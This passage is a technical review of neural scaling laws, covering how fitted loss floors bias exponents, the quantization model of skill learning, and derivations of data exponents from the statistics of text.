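Leaving out the floor also makes forecasts too optimistic. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) fitted power laws without a floor at compute budgets of up to 10²⁰ operations. At three times the largest of these budgets, the measured losses were higher than the fits predicted. Part of the gap may be because only three model sizes were tested at the larger budget, which may have missed the best size. The paper treats its exponents as valid only within the fitted range.

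Adding a floor creates a different problem, because a slow component looks almost constant over a limited range. Ignatov (2026), in *A Differential Theory of Quality–Resource Trade-offs for AI Model Selection*, gives a formula for the floor implied by three measurements equally spaced on a logarithmic scale. Rearranged, it is

E = (L₁·L₃ − L₂²) / (L₁ + L₃ − 2·L₂)

This is exact if the curve is one power law plus a constant. For a mixture of power laws, it gives the largest floor that the three points allow.

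Applying the formula to the example at x = 1, 1,000 and 1,000,000 gives a floor of 0.085, although the true floor is zero. The resulting curve, 0.085 + 0.915·x^(−0.22), passes through all three points, but it implies that two thirds of the loss at x = 1,000,000 is irreducible. Unlike the straight line from the initial slope, which was too optimistic, this curve is too pessimistic at x = 10⁹, where it predicts a loss of 0.094 and the true value is 0.063.

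In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 45 million to 2.6 billion parameters on web text. They fitted the loss as a floor plus two power laws in compute, which allows one component to decline more slowly than the other.

Some of the loss labelled irreducible in a fit with only one power law may be falling slowly. A component with an exponent of 0.03, for example, shrinks by only 7% when compute increases tenfold, but by about a third when compute increases a millionfold.

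Ignatov simulated error curves that had no floor to test how wrong a fitted floor can be. Each curve was a continuous mixture of power laws with exponents extending down towards zero. Ignatov added 2% noise and fitted one power law plus a floor to 11 points spanning a factor of about 160 in scale. The fitted floor ranged from 1% to 98% of the lowest error observed, depending on how much of the mixture had exponents close to zero.

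Ignatov fitted 117 published curves from fields such as computer vision, materials science and medicine. The median fitted floor was 96% of the lowest observed error, and a fit to one of the simulated curves without a floor gave the same figure. The real curves may still have floors, but a fit over so short a range is poor evidence for them.

### Checking a fitted floor

An error in the floor also distorts the exponent, because a higher floor leaves a smaller remainder that must fall more steeply. In *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022) trained an image model on up to 500 million examples and found that exponents from 0.24 to 0.40, each with its own floor, fitted its error curve almost equally well. An exponent of 0.24 fitted best, but 0.40 gave the best predictions beyond a billion examples. Since the higher exponent goes with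 a higher floor, the best-fitting curve's floor was too low.

Comparisons between exponents can be more reliable than the exponents themselves. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) studied models that handle both images and text, using six measurements per system over a roughly tenfold range of compute. Lowering the assumed floor reduced every exponent, but even with the floor at 5% of its fitted value, the exponent for one type of image-and-text model was 0.144, still about twice the text exponent of 0.073.

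The most direct way to check a fitted floor is to measure at larger scales. In the example, using the points at 1,000, 1,000,000 and 10⁹ lowers the implied floor from 0.085 to 0.017. If the fitted floor keeps falling as larger models are added, it probably includes components that decline slowly. With a single power law and a true floor, the estimate would stay the same apart from noise.

Fits along different resource axes can also give different floors. On the image benchmark ImageNet, Ignatov fitted error against parameters and against two measures of response time, and obtained floors ranging from 0.085 to 0.124. An error rate that no model could beat would be the same in all three fits. One reason for the differences is that the floor on one axis can include errors that more of another resource would remove. For the Pythia models, which were all trained on the same amount of text, the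 fitted floor on the parameter axis includes the extra loss caused by limited data.

*Skaling* fits the exponents without estimating the constant E. It fits differences in loss between pairs of runs in which one run has at least as many parameters and as much data as the other, so E cancels. This method reduced most of the Chinchilla formula's extrapolation errors. Slow components do not cancel, though, so the fitted exponents and coefficients still have to account for them.

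The loss of the best existing model sets an upper limit on the floor without any extrapolation. In one test of character-level prediction, *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) used an extrapolated floor of 0.593 bits per byte of text. The lowest loss any model had achieved was 0.638, by Kimi-K2-Base, so the true floor for that test cannot be higher than that. It could be well below 0.593 if part of the loss falls slowly.

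### What a steepening curve rules out

The local exponent of a fixed-weight sum of power laws with a non-negative floor can never rise. A loss curve that steepens on logarithmic axes under a fixed training recipe therefore cannot be such a sum.

The test also applies to components that are not power laws. A function is log-log convex if its graph on logarithmic axes is straight or bends upwards. A falling loss curve with this property never steepens on those axes. *Log-sum-exp neural networks and posynomial models for convex and log-log-convex data* (2018) credits the mathematician Kingman with the result that positive sums of power laws are log-log convex. *Disciplined Geometric Programming* (2018) states more generally that any sum of log-log convex functions is log-log convex. So if the total steepens, at least one of its components must steepen too.

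Exponential and abrupt improvements both steepen. The local exponent of e^(−x/τ) is x/τ, which grows without limit as x increases. The local exponent of the gamma mixture of exponentials described earlier rose from 0.25 to 0.50, and a series of abrupt improvements steepens when few improvements remain. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) describes the loss of language models as a sum of stepwise improvements on individual tokens. Such a sum can steepen or flatten, depending on how the learning times are spread.

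A curve can appear to fail the test even when all its components are power laws. For example, the measured curve can steepen if the evaluation set changes between measurements to include more material on which models improve quickly. Changes in training data or methods can also steepen the curve, which limits what the test can establish from frontier laboratories' loss records.

The test should use the whole loss, because subtracting a floor that is too high creates false steepening. In the two-component example, the local exponent of the whole loss falls from 0.13 at x = 1,000 to 0.105 at x = 1,000,000. Subtracting the false floor of 0.085 makes the exponent rise from 0.19 to 0.31 over the same range. However, a large true floor can hide real steepening in the reducible part of the loss, so a curve that only flattens may still have components that are not power laws.

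The test is also sensitive to noise because it compares slopes. If successive models differ in scale by a factor of ten and each measured loss has a random error of 1%, the difference between two neighbouring slopes has a standard error of about 0.011. A rise in the exponent from 0.08 to 0.09 could therefore easily be noise.

Many learning curves steepen at the start. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues describe three stages, in which a model first performs little better than random guessing, then improves quickly and finally settles into a power law. Because the curve steepens between the first two stages, a sum of power laws cannot describe the whole curve. Such a sum might still describe the final stage, which is the part that forecasters extrapolate.

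Some fits leave out the early part of the curve. *Neural Scaling Universality* omits the Chinchilla runs with the least training data, which do not follow the power laws it predicts for well-trained models. Such a fit can look like a clean power law even if the curve as a whole steepens.

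## Skills of unequal frequency: the quantization model

Abrupt improvements add up to a power law only if their learning times are spread in a particular way. This spread may arise because some facts and skills come up far more often than others, so a model learns the rare ones late. Word frequencies in ordinary text roughly follow a Zipf distribution, in which the frequency of the k-th most common word is proportional to a negative power of k. If skills have a similar distribution, their frequencies determine the scaling exponent.

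### A learner that only memorises

Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, worked out the consequences for a very simple learner. It stores every labelled item it sees, such as a word and its class, and recalls the label when the same item comes up again. It fails on any item it has not seen. If item i has frequency θi, the chance that it comes up next without having appeared in the first n examples is θi(1−θi)^n. The expected error is the sum over all items:

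error(n) = θ₁(1−θ₁)^n + θ₂(1−θ₂)^n + θ₃(1−θ₃)^n + …

Each term falls exponentially with n, and its learning time is about 1/θi. Suppose θi is proportional to i^(−(1+α)). After n examples, the learner has seen nearly all items with frequencies well above 1/n and few of those with frequencies well below it. The boundary lies at a rank k of about n^(1/(1+α)). The items beyond rank k have a total frequency proportional to k^(−α), so the error falls as n^(−α/(1+α)).

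This exponent is always below 1. Hutter also shows that if the list of items is infinite and their frequencies fall exponentially with rank, error is proportional to 1/n, a much steeper decline than most experiments find. If the list is finite, with m equally common items, error falls exponentially, as e^(−n/m). Hutter conjectures that the small exponents of real networks require data of unbounded complexity, because models with a fixed number of parameters typically have exponents of 1/2 or 1 once data are plentiful.

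### From frequencies to exponents

Memorisation does not explain how a model can add two numbers it has never seen together. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, replaced the memorised items with quanta, which are indivisible pieces of knowledge or skill. Their model rests on three hypotheses:

1. A network has either learned a quantum or not, and its loss depends only on which quanta it has learned.
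2. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and well-trained networks learn the most useful ones first. Scaling up adds the next quanta on the list.
3. The frequencies with which predictions use the quanta follow a power law.

The frequency of the k-th quantum is

p_k = k^(−(1+α)) / ζ(1+α)

where ζ is the Riemann zeta function, which makes the frequencies add up to 1. In the simplest version, each prediction depends on a single quantum. The loss on that prediction is b before the network learns the quantum and a afterwards. A network that has learned the first n quanta then has a loss of

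L(n) = a + (b − a)·(p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …) ≈ a + (b − a)/(α·ζ(1+α)) · n^(−α)

Here a is the irreducible loss, and the reducible loss is proportional to n^(−α).

The scaling exponents depend on how n grows with each resource. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N and the parameter exponent is α. If a network needs a fixed number of relevant examples to learn a quantum, it learns the quanta for which D·p_k exceeds that number. Then n grows as D^(1/(1+α)), and the data exponent is α/(1+α), the same as for Hutter's memoriser. Training steps have the same exponent as data if the time to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to its frequency.

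The table gives results for α = 0.4, which Michaud and colleagues used in a toy experiment, and for α = 0.083, the parameter exponent they measured for the Pythia language models.

| | α = 0.4 | α = 0.083 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter exponent | 0.40 | 0.083 |
| Data exponent | 0.29 | 0.077 |
| Cut in reducible loss from ten times the parameters | 60% | 17% |
| Cut in reducible loss from ten times the data | 48% | 16% |
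| Growth in quanta learned from ten times the data | 5.2 times | 8.4 times |
| Reducible loss left after a million quanta | 0.3% | 30% |

With α = 0.083, most of the loss comes from a huge number of rare quanta, and a model must learn about 4,200 times as many quanta to halve the loss.

These exponents follow from assuming that every unlearned quantum adds the same loss each time it is needed. Michaud and colleagues also consider a network that, without the right quantum, predicts each token according to its overall frequency. Missing quanta then add more loss on rare tokens than on common ones, and the loss falls as n^(−α) times a slowly growing logarithm. They call this correction small, but it is large when α is small. With α = 0.083, the local exponent is 0.048 after the network has learned a million quanta, and it rises slowly towards 0.083. A measured exponent can therefore be well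 below the α of the skill frequencies, even if all three hypotheses are true.

### Comparison with published exponents

If the parameter exponent is α, the model predicts a data exponent of α/(1+α), so researchers can test the model without identifying any quanta. The table applies this prediction to three fits for language models.

| Fit | Parameter exponent | Predicted data exponent | Measured data exponent |
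|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.095 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.37 |

Michaud and colleagues compared their prediction with exponents from many earlier studies. In most pairs from Rosenfeld and colleagues, the data exponent was smaller than the parameter exponent, as the model requires. The original Chinchilla exponents were slightly closer to the prediction than to the equal exponents that some other theories predict. Michaud and colleagues judged the evidence too messy to support or contradict their model.

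In the later refit of the Chinchilla data, the data exponent is larger than the parameter exponent. Kaplan and colleagues also found a larger data exponent, although they fitted the whole loss without a floor. Both results count against the simplest version of the quantization model, but fitted exponents also depend on the floor and the training recipe.

### The parity experiment

To test whether the mechanism can work in a real network, Michaud and colleagues built a data set of 500 known skills, each a sparse parity problem. The network receives 100 random bits and must predict whether the number of ones among three particular bits is odd or even. Each problem has its own three bits, and another 500 input bits indicate which problem to solve. With α = 0.4, the most common problem makes up about 35% of the examples and the rarest about one in 17,000.

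"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" trained networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons and, in separate runs, varied the amount of data from 10,000 to 5 million examples. On each problem, the loss stayed flat and then dropped abruptly. The drops came at different times, so the average loss declined smoothly, roughly as a power of parameters, data or training steps. Larger networks and networks trained on more data solved more problems, roughly in order of frequency.

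The measured exponents matched the theory less closely. The model predicts an exponent of 0.29 for training steps, but the experiment gave 0.45. Michaud and colleagues found that learning time scaled as frequency to the power −0.81 rather than −1, so the network learned rare problems sooner than expected. Putting this value into the model raises the predicted exponent only to about 0.35.

The limited number of problems may explain some of the remaining gap. The loss falls faster than n^(−0.4) because nothing is left to learn after the 500th problem. Summing over the unsolved problems gives a local exponent in n of 0.51 after ten problems are solved and 0.84 after a hundred.

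Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, derived the shape of the learning curve for each skill. In their model, the strength of a skill is the product of two adjustable numbers, analogous to two layers of a network. Each number grows at a rate proportional to the other, so learning starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off in an S-shaped curve:

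R_k(T)/S = 1 / (1 + (S/R_k(0) − 1)·e^(−2η·p_k·S·T))

R_k(T) is the strength of skill k after training time T, S is its full strength and η is the learning rate. The frequency p_k appears only in the product p_k·T, so a skill that is ten times rarer takes ten times as long to follow the same curve if it starts at the same strength. The general result for mixtures assumes components that follow the same curve at different speeds.

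Nam and colleagues obtain the same exponents for parameters, data and time as Michaud and colleagues. They also obtain a compute exponent of α/(α+2), which is 0.17 for α = 0.4 and 0.040 for α = 0.083. The best use of a compute budget is to train just long enough to learn the last skill that the network has room for. With α = 0.083, ten times the compute should be used to train a network with 3.0 times the parameters for 3.3 times as many steps, which is close to the equal scaling that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended.

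They then calibrated the model on a network learning a single parity problem. Without further fitting, the model predicted how a two-layer network would acquire each of five skills as training time, data or width increased. It also predicted the order and timing of learning in a small transformer. The experiment supports the predicted S-shaped curves and their spacing, but five skills are too few to test the sum over a long tail of skills. The model also has built-in skill functions, which a real network has to learn.

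### Do skills need equal and separate capacity?

The parameter exponent equals α only if rare skills take up as much capacity as common ones. Suppose instead that the k-th most common skill needs capacity proportional to k^γ. Learning n skills then takes capacity proportional to n^(1+γ), and the parameter exponent drops to α/(1+γ). With α = 0.4 and γ = 0.5, it would be 0.27. The exponent would then depend on how much capacity rare skills need as well as how rare they are.

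Skills may also share parameters. *Physics of Skill Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a Geometry model in which each skill corresponds to a direction in the space of a network's parameters. When there are more skills than dimensions, the directions overlap, and learning one skill can help or harm another. In simulations with 1,000 skills, the loss still fell as a power law in the number of dimensions over part of the range, but with a larger exponent than the quantization model predicts.

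If the frequency of the k-th skill is proportional to 1/k, then α is zero and the quantization model predicts an exponent of zero. The Geometry model gave about 0.34, and Liu and colleagues point out that this matches the original Chinchilla exponent for parameters. But the prediction of zero depends on the list of skills being endless. With a list of 1,000 skills that each take a separate and equal amount of capacity, the local exponent is already 0.22 after ten skills are learned and 0.43 after a hundred. The match with Chinchilla is therefore weak evidence for overlapping skills.

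### Does learning follow frequency?

Testing whether networks learn skills in order of frequency is difficult when common skills are also easy. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, separated frequency from ease using AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing against itself. The frequencies of the board positions in its games follow Zipf distributions with exponents of about 0.8 to 1.0. In Connect Four, the most common positions occur early and are the hardest to evaluate, because so many continuations are possible. A conventional solver needs exponentially more time for them than for rare positions.

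AlphaZero nevertheless had the lowest loss on the most common positions, so frequency affected loss more than difficulty did. But its loss rose smoothly as positions became rarer, whereas the quantization model predicts a sudden jump between learned and unlearned skills. Neumann and Gros suggest this is because board positions are not independent skills.

Even if frequency determines the order of learning, it need not determine the timing. Liu and colleagues trained a network on two parity problems, one appearing a tenth as often as the other. The rarer problem took only about twice as long to learn. They call this the Domino effect, because rapid progress on the rarer problem starts only when the network has finished learning the common one.

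They trace the effect to the optimizer, the rule that turns errors into parameter changes. Plain gradient descent changes parameters in proportion to the gradient, the signal from each error, so a skill that appears a tenth as often is learned about a tenth as fast. Other optimizers, including the widely used Adam, rescale the changes. In an extreme version, every parameter moves by the same amount and the gradient determines only the direction. The common skill then determines nearly all the directions until the network has learned it, after which the rarer skill can be learned at full speed.

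In the Domino model, a network learns skills one after another, and each takes the same number of steps. The number of learned skills is then proportional to the number of steps, and the step exponent is α instead of α/(1+α). For α = 0.4, the predicted exponent rises from 0.29 to 0.40. For α = 0.083, it rises only from 0.077 to 0.083, a difference that would be hard to detect in a language model.

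Liu and colleagues note that the refitted Chinchilla exponents, which are nearly equal, are closer to the Domino model than to the quantization model, but they do not claim that the Domino model fully describes scaling. When they repeated the experiment with 500 parity problems, the step exponent changed with Adam's settings. With the best-performing settings, it tended to lie between the two models' predictions. The same skill frequencies can therefore produce different step exponents under different training recipes.

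### When skills depend on one another

The quantization model treats skills as independent, but many skills build on simpler ones. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart, 2025) studies an artificial language with this structure. The language's rules expand each high-level symbol into a short string of lower-level symbols, and so on down to the tokens. At one level, the rules follow a Zipf distribution, with the k-th most common rule having a frequency proportional to k^(−(1+a)). At the other levels, all rules are equally common.

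When the task is to identify the top-level symbol from the tokens, the error eventually falls as the number of examples raised to the power −a/(1+a), which is Hutter's exponent. Experiments with deep convolutional networks agreed with this. The hierarchy determines how many examples are needed before the power law appears. With two levels, 100 symbols per level and 100 rules per symbol, it appears only well beyond 10,000 examples.

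Cagnetta and colleagues derive a different result for next-token prediction, where the Zipf distribution affects the details of the curve but not its overall exponent. The exponent depends on the hierarchy, which the model learns one level at a time, and each new level lets it use a longer stretch of preceding text. For example, if each level requires 100 times as much data as the one before and halves the remaining reducible loss, the exponent is 0.15 whatever the frequencies of the rules.

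This is a serious challenge to the quantization model, because language models are trained on next-token prediction. The loss can still be a sum of separate improvements, but their frequencies would no longer explain the exponent. But the language is much simpler than English, and only one of its levels has Zipf frequencies. Cagnetta and colleagues expect the result to hold when every level has them, but they have not derived that case.

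### Repeated data

The quantization model also suggests that, when text is scarce, extra data should help a large model more than a small one, if a network can learn only as many skills as its parameters and data both allow. In the Chinchilla formula, extra data instead reduces the loss by the same amount at every model size, because the formula adds separate penalties for limited parameters and limited data.

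Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, tested this on models trained repeatedly on the same text. Drawing on later work by Michaud, they used what they call the Quanta scaling law:

L(N, U) = E + (A/N + B/U^(1/(1+α)))^α

U is the number of unique tokens, and the inverse of the bracketed expression represents the number of skills learned. That number is proportional to N with unlimited data and to U^(1/(1+α)) with unlimited parameters, as in the original derivation. Xu and colleagues also proposed a version called SoftQ, which adds a constant for how sharply the limiting factor shifts from parameters to data.

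They fitted these formulas to 20 combinations of model size (72 million to 1.4 billion parameters) and data (100 to 400 million unique tokens). In a second test, they fitted the formulas only to runs with up to 300 million tokens and predicted the rest. The errors in the table are root-mean-square errors in nats.

| Formula | Fitted constants | Error on all runs | Error on held-out runs |
|---|---|---|---|
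| Chinchilla | 5 | 0.027 | 0.031 |
| Quanta | 4 | 0.013 | 0.015 |
| SoftQ | 5 | 0.008 | 0.006 |

The benefit of extra data grew with model size, and the Quanta formula halved the Chinchilla formula's error with one fewer constant. SoftQ did best, including on an independent set of runs. This supports a shared limit from parameters and data, but it does not show that the models learned discrete skills, because other mechanisms could produce the same interaction.

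The fitted exponent also gives an uncertain estimate of skill frequencies. For unlimited parameters, SoftQ gives a data exponent of 0.125, which implies α = 0.14. The same fit puts the irreducible loss at 0.31 nats, compared with 1.82 in the refitted Chinchilla formula. The two fits used different text, but a fourfold range of data is too narrow to distinguish a slow decline in loss from a floor.

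### Training frequencies and test frequencies

In the quantization model, a skill's frequency in the training data determines when the network learns it, while its frequency in the test data determines how much it contributes to the measured loss. The standard derivation assumes that these frequencies are equal. If the training frequencies are instead proportional to k^(−(1+α)) and the test frequencies to k^(−(1+δ)), the parameter exponent is δ and the data exponent is δ/(1+α). With α = 0.083 and δ = 0.4, the parameter exponent is 0.40 and the data exponent is 0.37, both far above their values for a test that matches the training text. The parameter exponent would then depend more on the skill frequencies in the test than on those in the training data.

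Neumann and Gros came close to testing this directly. Without retraining their AlphaZero agents, they varied how randomly the agents chose moves during evaluation, which changed how often different positions occurred. The exponent relating playing strength to network size changed along with the Zipf exponent of those positions, but the relation between the two exponents was not the straight line that the quantization model predicts. At the lowest levels of randomness, a few popular games accounted for 75% to 90% of all positions, so it is unclear how much the rare positions mattered.

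They also found that more frequent positions are not always more important. In Checkers and Oware, many games lead to the same endings, so some late positions are very common. Beyond a certain size, larger agents played worse. These agents evaluated late positions more accurately, but they were less accurate on the early positions that matter more for winning.

### If the tail bends or ends

The power law lasts only as long as the skill frequencies keep following a Zipf distribution. Suppose α = 0.083 and the list ends after a billion quanta. If we subtract the true floor from the loss, the local exponent is already 0.12 once the model has learned a thousand quanta, and 0.19 once it has learned a million. The end of the list affects the curve this early because, with such a small α, the missing rare quanta would have accounted for much of the loss.

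Estimating the floor from the same curve would hide the rising exponent, as in the earlier example of abrupt improvements that run out. Here the estimate would be too low by about a fifth of the total loss the quanta accounted for at the start.

The tail could also become steeper without ending. If α changes from 0.083 to 0.4 beyond the billionth quantum, the local exponent is 0.15 after a million quanta and reaches 0.40 at the billionth. Loss then falls faster than a forecast based on the earlier slope would predict. If α instead drops from 0.4 to 0.083 beyond the millionth quantum, the local exponent falls from 0.32 after a thousand quanta to 0.083 at the millionth. Much of what had looked like irreducible loss would then come from rare skills that larger models could still learn, though very slowly.

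The same change in the tail can affect parameter scaling and data scaling differently. If the frequencies eventually fall exponentially with rank, the reducible loss falls exponentially with the number of parameters, because each new quantum takes the same capacity. The loss falls only as 1/D with the amount of data D, as Hutter's result implies, because each new quantum is rarer than the last by a constant factor and needs more data by the same factor.

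## Predicting the exponent from measured statistics of text

No one has a complete list of the quanta in English, so theorists have to infer their frequencies from the same exponent that those frequencies are meant to explain. Cagnetta, Raventós, Ganguli and Wyart avoid this problem in *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* by starting from two measurable properties of text: how quickly correlations between tokens fade with distance, and how much a longer context improves prediction.

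### From context length to the data exponent

Suppose a model sees only the n tokens before the one it has to predict. Its lowest possible loss is the conditional entropy H(n), the uncertainty that remains after taking those n tokens into account. Extra context can only reduce this uncertainty. The theory assumes that it falls towards the irreducible loss E as a power of n:

H(n) − E ∝ n^(−γ)

In practice, a model trained on a limited amount of text cannot use all of this context. Distant tokens are only weakly related, and in a small sample, random variation hides weak relationships. To measure them, Cagnetta and the others count how often each vocabulary item appears n tokens after each other item, and subtract the frequency expected by chance. The strength of the strongest pattern in the resulting table is C(n), and they assume that it also falls as a power of distance:

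C(n) ∝ n^(−β)

(This β is unrelated to the data exponent in the Chinchilla formula.) Frequencies estimated from D tokens have random errors proportional to 1/√D. The pattern stands out only when C(n) is larger than this error, which takes an amount of text proportional to n^(2β). With D tokens, a model can therefore use context only up to a horizon

n*(D) ∝ D^(1/(2β))

If it makes full use of the context within the horizon and none beyond it, its loss is H(n*). Combining the formulas gives

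L(D) − E ∝ D^(−γ/(2β))

The predicted data exponent is γ/(2β). In TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, γ is 0.325 and β is 0.88, so ten times as much text extends the horizon by a factor of 3.7, which cuts the reducible loss by 35%.

The formula holds only if models learn quickly within the horizon, because a model that can detect a correlation still has to learn how to use it. Suppose the loss from poor use of context within the horizon shrinks as D^(−δ). If δ is larger than γ/(2β), the horizon limits progress and the exponent is γ/(2β). If δ is smaller, the exponent is δ. Shallow networks and models that count short sequences of tokens probably have the smaller δ, because the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with length.

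### A mixture of context lengths

In this mixture, component n is the improvement from seeing n preceding tokens instead of n − 1. Its size is H(n−1) − H(n), which is proportional to n^(−γ−1), and its learning time is proportional to n^(2β). The total size of the components that a model has yet to learn after D tokens is therefore proportional to D^(−γ/(2β)). This is the power-law spread of learning times that the general result for mixtures requires, and the condition on δ is the same as the earlier condition on how fast each component must fall.

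A single prediction can draw on many of these components, unlike in the simplest quantization model. The word that completes a sentence may depend on the previous word, the subject of the sentence and a character introduced a page earlier. A model would learn to use the nearest clues first, rather than the most frequent ones.

The evaluation weights matter here too, because a test on short passages leaves out the long-range components. The loss on such a test should stop following the predicted power law when the horizon approaches the passage length, even if a test on longer passages would show further improvement.

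On TinyStories, the exponent of the total loss seems to come from combining the learning curves for different context lengths. Cagnetta and colleagues examined the loss at context lengths of up to 12 tokens, using only runs with at least ten times the text needed to detect correlations at that distance. They subtracted a separate fitted floor for each length. In every case, the remaining loss fell with a steeper exponent than the one predicted for the total. The total falls more slowly because longer contexts become usable only with more training text.

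### Tests on two small corpora

The main experiments trained transformers built like GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, from scratch on TinyStories or on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The standard model had 98 million parameters, and the largest had 600 million. For each amount of text, the researchers checked whether a larger model would do better, to make sure that only the amount of data limited performance. Most training runs went through the text between 8 and 20 times, so "data" here means the amount of distinct text, as it did for Kaplan and colleagues.

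The table compares predicted exponents with those measured from the loss curves. The predicted ranges cover one standard error either way, and the measured ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy exponent γ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| Correlation exponent β | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted data exponent | 0.172 to 0.198 | 0.116 to 0.166 |
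| Measured on the 8 smallest amounts of data | 0.173 to 0.185 | 0.147 to 0.161 |
| Measured on the 12 smallest amounts of data | 0.149 to 0.175 | not available |

When fitted to eight points each, both measured exponents agree with their predictions, and the two corpora have different exponents. With all twelve points, the TinyStories exponent drops, barely overlaps with its prediction, and is no longer distinguishable from WikiText's. This flattening could have occurred because the horizon was approaching the models' maximum context length, but a floor in the loss would also cause it.

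The theory also predicts how the loss curves for different context lengths n are related. Doubling n should shift the curve to 2^(2β) times as much data and lower it by a factor of 2^γ. On TinyStories, the curve for 20 tokens of context should look like the curve for 10 tokens, but with 3.4 times as much data and a loss 20% lower. Rescaling the curves to undo these shifts should make them all coincide, and they did coincide closely for the GPT-2-style models on both corpora. On TinyStories, moving β outside its measured range made the match visibly worse.

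The results are less consistent for models built like LLaMA, Meta's family of language models. On TinyStories, their curves coincided best with β between 0.6 and 0.7, well below the measured 0.88. A β of 0.65 would imply a data exponent of 0.25, but the models' total loss was still compatible with 0.185. The paper does not explain this discrepancy.

### How much the agreement establishes

*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* describes its prediction as free of fitted parameters, but forecasters would still have to train a model before using it. There are far too many possible contexts to estimate H(n) by counting, so Cagnetta and colleagues took γ from the losses of the model trained on the most text. Other kinds of model gave nearly the same curve, which suggests that γ describes the text. For WikiText, however, the estimate rests on only three points, and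 the uncertainty in β makes the test easy to pass. Any cut in loss between 23% and 32% from ten times the data would fit the prediction.

Ignoring the floor also makes it harder to compare these exponents with others. The formula describes the reducible loss, but the researchers estimated both γ and the measured data exponents from straight-line fits to the whole loss. This could lower the predicted and measured exponents by similar amounts, so they might agree even if both were too small. For instance, if a third of the loss in both TinyStories fits were irreducible, the exponent of the reducible part would be not 0.185 but about 0.28, which happens to be the data exponent that Hoffmann and colleagues reported. To explain the gap, *Neural Scaling Universality* instead proposes that the smaller exponents describe early training and that later training follows a steeper, fixed exponent.

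Experiments with simplified text are harder to reconcile with the theory. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* trained two-layer transformers on educational web pages and on text generated by progressively simpler models. The simplest was a bigram model, which chooses each token based only on the previous one. The data exponent, fitted with a floor, stayed near 0.5 for all of these texts. A longer horizon doesn't help predict bigram text, so its exponent must reflect learning within the horizon. According to the theory, ordinary text should have a smaller exponent, because its long-range structure takes more data to learn. Such shallow networks may not meet the fast-learning condition, but that alone would not explain why the exponent hardly changed.

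The horizon argument does not set a strict limit on learning either. Transformers trained on an artificial hierarchical language behaved as the theory predicts, but convolutional networks, which apply the same operation at every position, needed less data. Natural language may also contain structure that a better architecture could exploit before correlations between pairs of tokens become detectable.

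### Longer contexts, code and mathematics

The horizon in these experiments reached only a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences. At the TinyStories rate, extending it from 30 tokens to 100,000 would take about 1.6 million times as much text. The exponent could change over such a range. In WikiText, correlations decay at a different rate beyond about 32 tokens, and the researchers used only the shorter distances. If β were half as large at longer distances and γ stayed the same, the data exponent would double.

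Evidence at much longer distances supports the assumption about entropy. In *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025), Scheibner, Smith and Bialek found that in many English texts, the uncertainty about what comes next keeps falling as the context grows to at least 10,000 characters. They also found that models learn long-range structure only gradually during training, as the theory would suggest.

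Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, measured how much the loss falls each time the context doubles. Taking differences removes the unknown floor. They tested four open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters on 500 historical books and 500 long scientific documents. The gain from doubling shrank as a power of context length over three orders of magnitude. Its exponent, which corresponds to γ, was 0.27 to 0.36 for books and 0.31 to 0.38 for scientific documents, depending on the model. These values are close to those for TinyStories and WikiText.

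Lufkin and colleagues also tested 228 collections of Python and Rust code and 56 projects in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. For Python and Rust, each doubling of context helped about equally until the context reached roughly a kilobyte (a few hundred tokens). For Lean, the gain from each doubling rose at first and peaked at a few hundred bytes. Neither curve followed a single power law, so there was no single γ to put into the formula.

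If correlations in code also fade as a power of distance, equal gains from each doubling of the horizon would make the loss fall by a fixed amount for every tenfold increase in data. On logarithmic axes, the curve would get steeper throughout the range of context lengths that the TinyStories and WikiText experiments covered. It would stop steepening once the horizon passed about a kilobyte and further doublings started to help less.

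Researchers have not yet tested the theory on the mixtures of web text, code and mathematics that frontier developers use. Measuring one β for the whole mixture might not be enough, because the strongest long-distance correlations could come from one kind of text and be irrelevant to the others. The theory also applies only when data is the sole limit. It gives no exponent for model size or compute, and forecasts for future models usually depend on both.

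### When limited width produces the scaling

Enoch and Dohmatob (2026), in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, derive a scaling law for model size. Their model predicts the next token from the current one alone, so context length plays no part. With a vocabulary of d tokens, a full table of predictions would need d² numbers. The model instead represents each token by a fixed list of N random numbers, where N is the width, and learns the best predictions it can make from these lists. Enoch and Dohmatob measure how much its squared error exceeds that of the full table.

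A narrow model cannot store a separate prediction for every token, so it favours common ones. If the current token has frequency p, the fraction of its error that remains is about

1 / (1 + p/ν)

where ν is a threshold that falls as the width grows. The model has removed half of the error for tokens with frequency ν, most of it for much more common tokens, and very little for much rarer ones. The total is again a mixture, but its components are the possible current tokens, and each improves gradually with width.

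The result depends on how unequal the token frequencies are. Suppose the k-th most common token has a frequency proportional to k^(−z), and the training text is large enough that sampling error is negligible.

- If z is above 1, the excess error falls as N^(−(z−1)), a power law.
- If z equals 1, the excess error is proportional to log(d/N)/log d for widths far below d. With a vocabulary of 50,000, each tenfold increase in width removes about 21% of the original excess, which is not a power law.
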